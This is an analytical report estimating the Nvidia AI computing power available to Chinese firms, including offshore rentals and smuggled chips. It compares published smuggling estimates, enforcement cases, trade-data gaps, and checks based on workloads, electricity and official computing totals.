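- Sold from 2022 to the end of 2025: about 20 million H100e
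- Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services: about 16 million
- Without the chips that leading American AI laboratories use: about 11 million
- After a further deduction from Nvidia's smaller customers: about 9 million

The upper figure measures how much computing power was available to rent, so it would be right only if Chinese firms had rented all of it. The lower figure is equivalent to a Chinese share of about 7%. The range is so wide because there is almost no evidence about where the share falls between 7% and 100%.

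King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That is within ChinaTalk's range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both rely on public reports of the same kinds of deals. Any error in those reports, such as counting a planned cluster as a running one, would affect both.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use this computing power for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Those delays would matter if a company tried to combine chips in Norway and Malaysia for a single training run, but they matter much less when all the chips are at one site, since engineers can start and monitor the run from Beijing. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly train their latest models in Southeast Asia, which weakens ChinaTalk's argument.

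### How offshore chips change ByteDance's rank

ByteDance can appear to have less computing power than Tencent or several times as much, depending on which offshore chips are counted. The comparison below starts with Omdia's counts for 2023 and 2024, treats all the 2024 chips as H20s, and adds the roughly 10,000 H200s that each company had reportedly received by August 2026. It then adds offshore chips one group at a time.

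| What the total includes | ByteDance, H100e | Tencent, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips from Omdia's counts, plus H200s | 59,000 | 94,000 |
| The same, plus chips in Norway, Aolani's existing hardware and Tencent's Japanese contract | 69,000 | 132,000 |
| The same, plus all of Nusajaya | 653,000 | 132,000 |
| The same, plus Aolani's planned cluster | 743,000 | 132,000 |

ByteDance would overtake Tencent if it used 11% of Nusajaya's estimated computing power. Aolani's planned cluster alone would also be enough. If Oracle's chips in Johor serve ByteDance on anything near the scale SemiAnalysis expected, ByteDance can use far more computing power than Tencent, even though it may own less.

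Both companies' totals leave out A100s, A800s, H20s bought in 2025 and any smuggled chips. Tencent's total also leaves out its other rentals in Southeast Asia. Alibaba can't be ranked because its 2024 purchases and offshore chips are both unknown.

ByteDance's position inside China may also be stronger than the first row suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company uses about 20% of the country's data-centre capacity, much of it in rented buildings, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Because that capacity also runs ordinary servers and Chinese chips, the estimate is evidence that ByteDance uses a great deal of computing, but not that it has more Nvidia chips than Tencent on the mainland.

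## Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips can add to the fleets on the Chinese mainland, but Nvidia's official sales to China and contracts for offshore computing don't include them. Three public estimates of their number have medians ranging from 140,000 to 660,000. Most of that gap arises because the estimates cover different periods and use different units.

### Three estimates in different units

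The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made the earliest of these estimates in 2023, when it expected smugglers to be able to bring in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 in 2024.

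| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | About 17,500 to 780,000 | Number of sellers × chips per seller |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | H100e | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | CNAS's figure for 2024, plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100e | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged smuggling cases, blended with seller reports |

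ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, on the assumption that smugglers mostly chose H100s and H200s. It then added its own median of 312,000 H100e for 2025. The ends of its range are also simple sums:

- Low end: 17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500
- High end: 780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000

Adding the two years' low ends together and their high ends together gives the correct combined range only if an estimate that is too low for one year is always too low for the other. If the two years' errors are independent, the combined range should be narrower.

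Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the three estimates in the same units, year by year:

| | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. The two also convert CNAS's count differently. Epoch AI treats it as about two-thirds Hoppers and one-third A100s, and so gets 103,000 H100e rather than 140,000.

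*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This may be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, in which case the figure should be in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips. It may instead be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips.

None of the estimates covers 2026. All three effectively begin in 2024, because there is little evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy researcher Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of it before October 2023, when the United States barred the A800 and H800.

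### How the models turn evidence into a total

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It adds up alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, and separately estimates how many smuggled chips pass through sellers in China. If both methods worked perfectly, they would give the same total.

#### Court and press cases

Epoch AI's list of cases comes from indictments and investigative journalism. Its 12 entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) account for 89% of that computing power.

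The model reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increases the result to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, looks like this:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 ≈ 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 ≈ 56,000 H100e
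- The ten other cases: about 28,000 H100e
- Total after an 80% allowance for accurate reporting: 190,000 × 80% ≈ 152,000 H100e
- Total if investigators have detected 25% of smuggling: 152,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 608,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this method. The estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on any other input. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. These results nearly match the simulation's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

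No data on chip smuggling supports the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI chose it partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. Investigators may also be more likely to find large smuggling operations than small ones. If so, they may already have found most of the chips, and dividing the number found by 25% would greatly overstate the total.

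#### Reports about sellers

Sellers are easier to observe because they need customers, and Chinese law does not prohibit selling the chips. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Values near the middle of these ranges give:

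75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 82% ≈ 146,000 chips

That estimate is close to CNAS's median, which is unsurprising because Epoch AI took much of this method from CNAS. The number of chips per seller is the weakest part of the estimate, because a few very large sellers could double the total, and a reporter who sees one order usually can't tell how many orders the seller fills in a year.

CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The quantities sellers stated implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could be advertising the same chips, or offering chips they would obtain only after a customer paid.

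Estimates based on sales figures can also be wrong if they use the wrong price. Allen cites The Information's interviews with people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At about $25,000 a chip, the manufacturer's price implied by the H100 cases in Epoch AI's list, $800 million (eight networks at $100 million each) would buy about 32,000 chips. At twice that price, which Epoch AI considers possible on the black market, it would buy about 16,000.

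#### Combining the two methods

The seller method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two methods' estimates, giving more weight to the cases. Averaging raises the low end of the interval to 290,000, which is higher than either method gives alone.

Averaging the two estimates makes the result look more certain than it is. Errors in independent estimates partly cancel out, but these estimates are not fully independent, since some of the chips on sale in China probably came from the schemes in the case list. A more cautious method would pick one of the two estimates at random in each run of the simulation, which would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

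Trade data play no part in this calculation. Epoch AI published its comparison of customs records five months later, as a separate test.

### The Supermicro case and its effect on the estimates

In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The usually quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Supermicro allegedly sold to an intermediary company, not necessarily of those diverted to China.

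The amount that reached China is less certain. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically states that $510 million of servers arrived, in April and May of 2025. It also alleges that the intermediary sent most of its servers on to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips, these amounts correspond to:

| Value of servers that reached China | Chips | H100e |
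|---|---|---|
| $510 million, stated specifically | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| $1.25 billion, low end of Epoch AI's range | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| $2.5 billion, the whole alleged scheme | 80,000 | 141,000 |

After news of the 2026 arrests in the case, ChinaTalk increased its estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. It had raised the lower bound for smuggling in its simulation, which pulled up the median.

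The size of the change suggests that ChinaTalk's earlier median depended heavily on the few cases then known, because a model that already allowed for undetected smuggling would have included some schemes of this kind. It also means that the estimates partly measure enforcement. A year with many prosecutions will seem to have more smuggling than a year in which equally large schemes go undetected.

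Epoch AI's method is even more sensitive to a single case. Each H100e that remains after the case-specific reductions adds 3.2 H100e to the total, because the model multiplies by 80% and divides by 25%. In the rough calculation above, removing the Supermicro case would lower the result from 608,000 to about 270,000 H100e. Epoch AI would probably revise its assumed detection rate if the case collapsed, but it has no firm evidence for a new rate.

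### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker because it is mainly a difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites it checked. That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, most of them apparently Blackwells.

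The chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue are not necessarily in China. The two counts may have different dates, and some chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not checked. Megaspeed could also have sold some to a lawful buyer. Epoch AI therefore considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips are in China, a range of 0 to 111,000 H100e from this one company.

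Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Ending sales was a precaution and doesn't establish that chips had gone to China. Nvidia had said more generally that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's own catalogue records where 86,000 chips were but not where the rest were, so it can't establish whether any went to China.

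Three governments have looked into Megaspeed. The US Department of Justice confirmed in November 2026 that it was leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police concluded in February that they had too little evidence of an offence by the company's former chief executive, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether the company's local affiliate re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

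Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published list of serial numbers and locations could justify removing many of the 50,000 chips from the smuggling estimates, or greatly strengthen the case for including them.

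### The gap in Malaysian trade data

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on catching anyone. In September 2026, Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared what the two countries had recorded about the same trade in 2024 and 2025:

$3.8 billion of servers imported by China from Malaysia − $0.6 billion exported by Malaysia to China = $3.2 billion

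The two figures should nearly match. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, says importing countries usually record a slightly higher value because they include freight and insurance. Those costs are far too small to explain why China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. The cumulative gap between US and Chinese records of China's exports to the United States was only 1.3% from 2018 to 2024, although CFR notes that the gap was larger in some individual years.

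Shipment through a third place is a better innocent explanation for the gap. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong. When the distributor sends them on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia, where they were made. CFR notes that trade through Hong Kong used to create a similar gap between Chinese and US records.

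Supermicro's plant in Johor, Malaysia, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025), and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles servers there. At Supermicro's maximum rate, racks worth an average of only $53,000 would add up to $3.2 billion in a year. They could contain ordinary processors or H20s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until April 2025. Indirect shipping could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but only if Malaysia's records show correspondingly large exports to Hong Kong or another transit point.

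Tax evasion is a less convincing explanation. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes a large gap in US–China trade data that reflects under-reported imports into the United States. Importers who face tariffs have a reason to declare too little. In the Malaysian case, by contrast, the importing country recorded more than the exporting one, as one would expect if exporters were hiding goods that US rules restrict but Chinese buyers can import openly.

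Malaysian customs has found shipments that fit this pattern. In June 2026, it seized 72 servers with AI chips, together worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another interception in October. Both shipments had false customs descriptions. Their combined value is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, and both were intercepted after the period the gap covers.

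If the whole gap consisted of smuggled servers with the same price and chip mix as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 102,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, which is 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. This figure can't be added to the median because the trade data may cover chips from the Supermicro, Megaspeed or other cases already included in it.

### Whether any of the chips can be assigned to a firm

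Records that identify buyers cover very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigative group, used trade records to identify six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies.

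At about $30,000 a chip, all of this amounts to roughly 520 chips, or 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. But even if one AI company had received all 520 chips, they would hardly change an estimate of its fleet.

Reports about larger deals usually describe the buyer without naming it. One broker told journalists about a $120 million order that Epoch AI counts as 2,400 chips. The customer was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, not an AI laboratory or a hyperscaler. The Supermicro allegations concern many more chips, but accounts of the case trace them to intermediaries rather than to the end users.

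Among AI developers, DeepSeek faces the most specific smuggling allegations, which Nvidia disputes. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also reports traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but these could come from either smuggled or rented chips. No public evidence supports an estimate of how many smuggled chips ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu has.

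Denials don't establish that a firm has no smuggled chips. Investigators may truthfully report finding nothing because they have not yet looked in the right place. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said it had found no evidence of illegal trade in AI chips, according to Kamel (2025), in *MITI*. Sixteen months later the ministry was investigating possible re-exports by Megaspeed's affiliate.

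#### Why a proportional share is unsound

With no evidence about individual buyers, an estimator might divide the national total in proportion to official purchases. Omdia's count implies that ByteDance bought about 21% of the H20s sold in 2024. Applying that share to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives:

- Low end: 21% × 290,000 ≈ 61,000 H100e
- Median: 21% × 660,000 ≈ 139,000 H100e
- High end: 21% × 1.6 million ≈ 336,000 H100e

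If the Hopper chips that Omdia credited to ByteDance for 2024 were all H20s, the median would be about four times their combined computing power. It would not be based on any evidence that ByteDance had bought smuggled chips.

Official purchases are also a poor guide to who buys smuggled chips. ByteDance can rent Blackwells in other countries and would risk losing access to them if it broke US rules. A university or a smaller company with no foreign business may have fewer alternatives to smuggled chips. Resellers might still prefer large customers, so the share of smuggled chips that goes to a company like ByteDance could be much lower or much higher than 21%.

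Smuggled chips probably also reach firms in large, irregular amounts. One firm might have 50,000 smuggled chips while three similar firms have none. Dividing the total evenly would assign 12,500 chips to each firm, which would be wrong for all four even though the total is correct.

Some smuggled chips may not be in any firm's fleet. If the listings that CNAS found were real and didn't overlap, about 100,000 chips were still for sale in December 2024, more than two-thirds of its median estimate of chips smuggled that year. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters of them harder to keep running.

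Assigning a company a proportional share can also count the same chips twice. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek already includes 10,000 H100s that DeepSeek could not have bought officially, and IDC's count of Nvidia cards in China may include smuggled ones. The national estimates are more useful for checking claims about individual firms. For example, a company with 500,000 H100e of smuggled chips by the end of 2025 would have received about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for the entire country.

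## Checks against workloads, electricity and official computing totals

Instead of counting chips, estimators can start from the work that China's AI chips do, the electricity available to run them, or the total computing power the Chinese government reports. These methods mostly give figures for the whole country, and they cover Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's.

### Workloads

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power in 2026, by different authors. One adds up chips, and the other works out how many chips Chinese AI services need:

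- Chips busy with inference at any moment: 237,000 H100e
- Chips installed for inference, if each is busy 55% of the time: 237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e
- With chips for training: 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e
- All chips, if 20% are in use: 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 237,000 is a sum of estimates for different services. The largest, 50,000 H100e, is for businesses that build AI models into their own software. ChinaTalk based it on an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations had each used more than 1 trillion tokens in a year, and about 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. At an assumed 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, those customers need at least:

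(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) ÷ 0.8 million ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

ChinaTalk then added OpenAI's American competitors and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. It had less evidence for some other services. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and anything overlooked together make up 75,000 H100e, almost a third of the total.

For training, ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and added 50% because it suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their computing. It then assumed a number of training runs at five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked organisations, and added video, image and self-driving models. This came to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each supplies 2,336 hours,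 so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.

#### The division by 20%

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, so the number to divide by 20% is the number of chips in use. The 558,000 already includes about 194,000 H100e of inference chips that are idle between requests, as well as training chips that are unused for two-thirds of the year. Dividing it by 20% therefore counts the same idle time twice.

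Using only busy chips gives a much lower total:

- Busy with training, on average: 298 million hours ÷ 8,760 ≈ 34,000 H100e
- Busy with training or inference: 237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e
- All chips: 271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

| Share of all chips busy at a given moment | ChinaTalk's total | Total from busy chips only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
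| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

ChinaTalk's calculation would be correct if 20% were the share of chips in working clusters, whether busy or not. But four out of five chips would then be in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service. Fewer than 10% of all chips would be busy at any moment, which is just below the range ChinaTalk considers plausible.

#### The match with the count of chips

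ChinaTalk's count of chips also came to about 2.8 million H100e. Its authors compared their results only after finishing, and they took the match as a sign that they might be on the right track, though they acknowledged that both could be wrong. But correcting the division reduces the workload estimate to half the count.

The correction doesn't show that the count is wrong. ChinaTalk gives the count a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which overlaps the corrected range of 0.9 million to 2.7 million. The count also includes about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese users rent abroad, whereas the 20% describes chips that China has bought. Without the rented chips, the count falls to 1.8 million. Comparing that figure with the corrected range is still inexact, because the workload estimate includes some work done on rented chips.

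The correction matters more for Nvidia's share. Chinese-made chips account for 904,000 H100e, or 32%, of ChinaTalk's count, and more than three-quarters of that comes from Huawei. Subtracting the 904,000 leaves 1.9 million H100e for foreign chips in the published workload estimate, but only about 450,000 in the corrected one.

That remainder roughly equals Nvidia's official sales to China, which would mean Chinese firms use almost no smuggled or rented chips. Since they clearly do rent chips abroad, at least one input is probably wrong. ChinaTalk may have underestimated the workload, or overestimated either utilization or the computing power of Chinese chips.

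#### Whether chips are really that idle

A busy share of 20% is believable for some owners. The state research academy CAICT found in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and said those led by local governments or state investors particularly needed improvement. ChinaTalk describes how companies and local governments rushed to buy chips, then left them in scattered, low-quality centres or in places without demand.

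The national busy share of 20% is much less believable for the leading AI companies. Zhipu's shortage of computing power in 2026 would be hard to explain if 80% of its chips were idle. Applying the national share to a company like Zhipu or ByteDance would therefore overstate its fleet. If a company needed 50,000 busy chips, its estimated fleet would be 250,000 chips at a busy share of 20%, but about 91,000 at 55%.

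#### A test against official token counts

The Chinese government publishes the number of tokens that AI models process, which can be used to test ChinaTalk's assumed speed. Daily use rose from 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion by March 2026 (Fujian government, 2026). *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports about 21,100 trillion tokens for all of 2025.

DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that its serving system handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one day, on an average of 1,814 H800s. That is about 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, 22 times ChinaTalk's assumption.

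| Official token count | Busy H100e at 0.8 million tokens per hour | Busy H100e at 17.8 million tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 3.0 million | 135,000 |
| March 2026 | 7.3 million | 327,000 |

At ChinaTalk's speed, the March workload would need more than twice as many chips as China has in any of ChinaTalk's central estimates, so that speed is evidently too low for most of the tokens in the official count. DeepSeek's speed may be too high, because its engineers are unusually good at saving computing power and more than half of its input tokens repeated text the system had already processed. Chips also process input much faster than they generate output, so the result depends on the mix of the two, which the official count doesn't give.

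The workload estimate of 327,000 is 38% higher than ChinaTalk's 237,000, even though it leaves out work that isn't measured in tokens, such as ranking videos. The workload method can therefore give a rough idea of national demand, but an error in one assumed speed can change the result more than tenfold.

### Electricity

The power capacity of a firm's data centres limits how many chips it can run. SemiAnalysis, which has mapped more than 1,000 data-centre sites in China, estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the combined capacity of those sites at over 24 gigawatts (GW).

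Converting this into chips requires a figure for power per chip. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, but its server also contains processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. Allowing about 15% more for storage and network equipment gives 1.47 kilowatts:

- ByteDance's capacity: 24 GW × 20% = 4.8 GW
- Hopper-class chips it could power: 4.8 GW ÷ 1.47 kilowatts ≈ 3.3 million

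ByteDance can't have anywhere near 3.3 million Nvidia chips in China. That many H100s would cost about $84 billion at Epoch AI's price, and Nvidia officially sold only about 1.9 million AI chips to all Chinese customers. Most of ByteDance's capacity must be used for ordinary servers or Chinese AI chips. Some may be empty, since a tenant can rent space before its equipment arrives.

The upper limit of 3.3 million chips is approximate. If the 24 GW includes power for cooling, less is available for chips. China's largest data centres use an average of 1.34 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Dividing by 1.34 lowers the limit to about 2.4 million chips. But H20s use less electricity than H100s, so the same amount of power could run more of them.

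The 230,000 Hopper chips that Omdia attributed to ByteDance for 2024 would need at most about 340 megawatts (MW), or 7% of the company's capacity. A fleet three times as large would need at most 21%. Available electricity therefore doesn't rule out either fleet size. SemiAnalysis plans to add the AI share of each data centre to its model, which would make this check much more useful.

National capacity is also uncertain. Goldman Sachs expected it to reach 30 GW in 2025, 25% more than the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

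Chinese hyperscalers also lease data centres abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect this capacity to double from 2026 to nearly 4 GW in 2029, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. That could power about 1.4 million Hopper-class chips, somewhat more than ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access. But the 2 GW also powers ordinary servers, and the figure excludes chips that these firms rent from Western cloud companies.

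#### Individual sites

Plans for individual data centres give more detail but have the same weakness. ByteDance plans to install 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each at a data centre in Datong, in northern China, according to SCMP. Each cabinet could power one server with eight H100s, so the site could hold about 125,000 of them. Yet the reported investment of $614 million would buy only about 24,000 H100s, even if ByteDance spent nothing on the buildings. ByteDance must have a separate budget for chips or intend to fill most of the cabinets with cheaper equipment.

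A planned site may also take years to fill. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus designed for 800 MW, all for two internet companies. The builders had delivered 120 MW, enough for about 82,000 Hopper-class chips, while the full design could power about 544,000.

Satellite images can show how much of a site has been built. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain how Epoch AI uses them. Researchers identify the cooling units on each building and estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives the power available for computing equipment. They then divide that power among the chips that were probably on sale about four months before the building opened.

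The estimate for Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, excludes buildings with few cooling towers, which were unlikely to house AI chips. Blurred images of moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that other buildings were running. These working buildings contained an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. All of this capacity comes from Huawei chips.

ByteDance may use a second site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site's computing power at 123,000 H100e and the power for its computing equipment at 221 MW, but treats ByteDance's role as speculative. If ByteDance uses the whole site, it alone would provide about twice the 59,000 H100e that Omdia's counts and the reported H200 deliveries imply for the company on the mainland.

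If Epoch AI is right that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, the chips there would not add to ByteDance's Nvidia fleet. Epoch AI infers the maker mainly from which chips were available. Satellite images don't show who made the chips, and the power figure is little help in identifying them, because 221 MW could also run about 150,000 Nvidia H100s.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the VNET site and a Huawei site at Wuhu. This makes it less likely that any firm has a single mainland site with several hundred thousand H100e of Nvidia chips. It doesn't limit the possible size of a fleet spread over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find from space.

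### Official computing totals

China's government reports the country's total computing power for AI, which it calls intelligent computing power. The total was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. Several accounts, including Liu's and CCPIT's, don't state how many bits each operation has. As with Zhipu's hypothetical 100,000 petaflops, the number of chips depends on this format:

| Format | Peak speed of an H100, trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 1.59 million petaflops |
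|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 803,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.61 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 23.7 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it would exceed Epoch AI's estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, of about 20 million H100e for the whole world. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports that the full text of the National Data Administration's annual report, published in June 2026, specifies 16-bit operations. This settles the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit, which would otherwise change the result twofold. The main Nvidia chips have the same speed relative to an H100 in both formats, so the 1.61 million figure can be compared with other estimates in H100e.

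The number format also affects comparisons between years. The previous annual report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gave a total of 280 exaflops, measured in 32-bit operations and covering computing of all kinds. The 2025 total of 1,590 exaflops is nearly six times as large, but much of the difference comes from the change of definition.

Comparisons with other countries can go wrong in the same way. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese total with the country's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers, though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic on machines whose owners choose to submit results, and few of China's AI clusters appear in it.

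#### Room for Nvidia chips in the official total

The official total provides a rough check on the estimates of smuggled chips. It presumably covers only computing inside China, so offshore chips don't enter the sum:

1.61 million − 0.90 million Chinese-made − 0.46 million officially imported ≈ 0.25 million H100e

The remainder is well below ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 H100e for smuggled chips and Epoch AI's 660,000. Epoch AI says its figure is roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a national total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter more than the official total.

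The difference isn't strong evidence that the smuggling estimates are too high. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for Chinese-made chips runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, so the remainder could be from 50,000 to 590,000. Owners may also leave smuggled chips out of their reports to the government, and chips still in warehouses may not count.

#### Growth without Nvidia

The official total has grown quickly since 2025, while Nvidia's official sales to China almost stopped.

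| Date | Official total, exaflops | Format | H100e if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Not stated | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16-bit | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Not stated | 2.62 million |

The June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS comes from the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). It is almost certainly a 16-bit figure too, because Zhou and Tang (2026) report growth of 177% over the following year in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, and 788 × 2.77 ≈ 2,183, close to their total of 2,185. Zhou and Zhao (2026) give no format for the September 2026 figure in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, but it fits the same series.

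The total therefore rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. The roughly 20,000 H200s known to have reached the mainland account for 2% of that. The rest must have come from Chinese chips, smuggled chips, chips bought earlier, or better reporting. Official monitoring is still incomplete. In July 2026, about 70% of the country's computing resources were in a live national database, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The total could rise as more data centres report, even if nobody installs more chips.

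Outside estimates are now higher still. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million accessed remotely. The remaining 3.6 million is about 1 million more than the official total for September. Unreported smuggled chips could explain part of the gap, as could differences in how Chinese chips are rated.

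The government does not break down its total by company or chipmaker. If ByteDance had a fifth of the 2025 total, matching its share of data-centre capacity, it would have about 320,000 H100e. That figure would include Huawei chips, and it would be right only if AI chips made up the same share of capacity in ByteDance's data centres as in other operators'.

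## Why the counts are hard to verify

An Nvidia chip can pass through several companies before an AI developer uses it. Each has some information about where the chip is, but none has to publish a full account, so estimators usually see only totals.

### One chip's route

A Chinese firm might rent a B200 in Malaysia that Nvidia first sold to a server maker in Taiwan. Nvidia knows this direct customer but can only estimate who the final customer will be. The server maker might then install the chip in a rack and ship it to a distributor in Singapore, perhaps to a warehouse. The exporter must declare the shipment to customs, but public trade statistics combine the value of many servers and don't list chip models.

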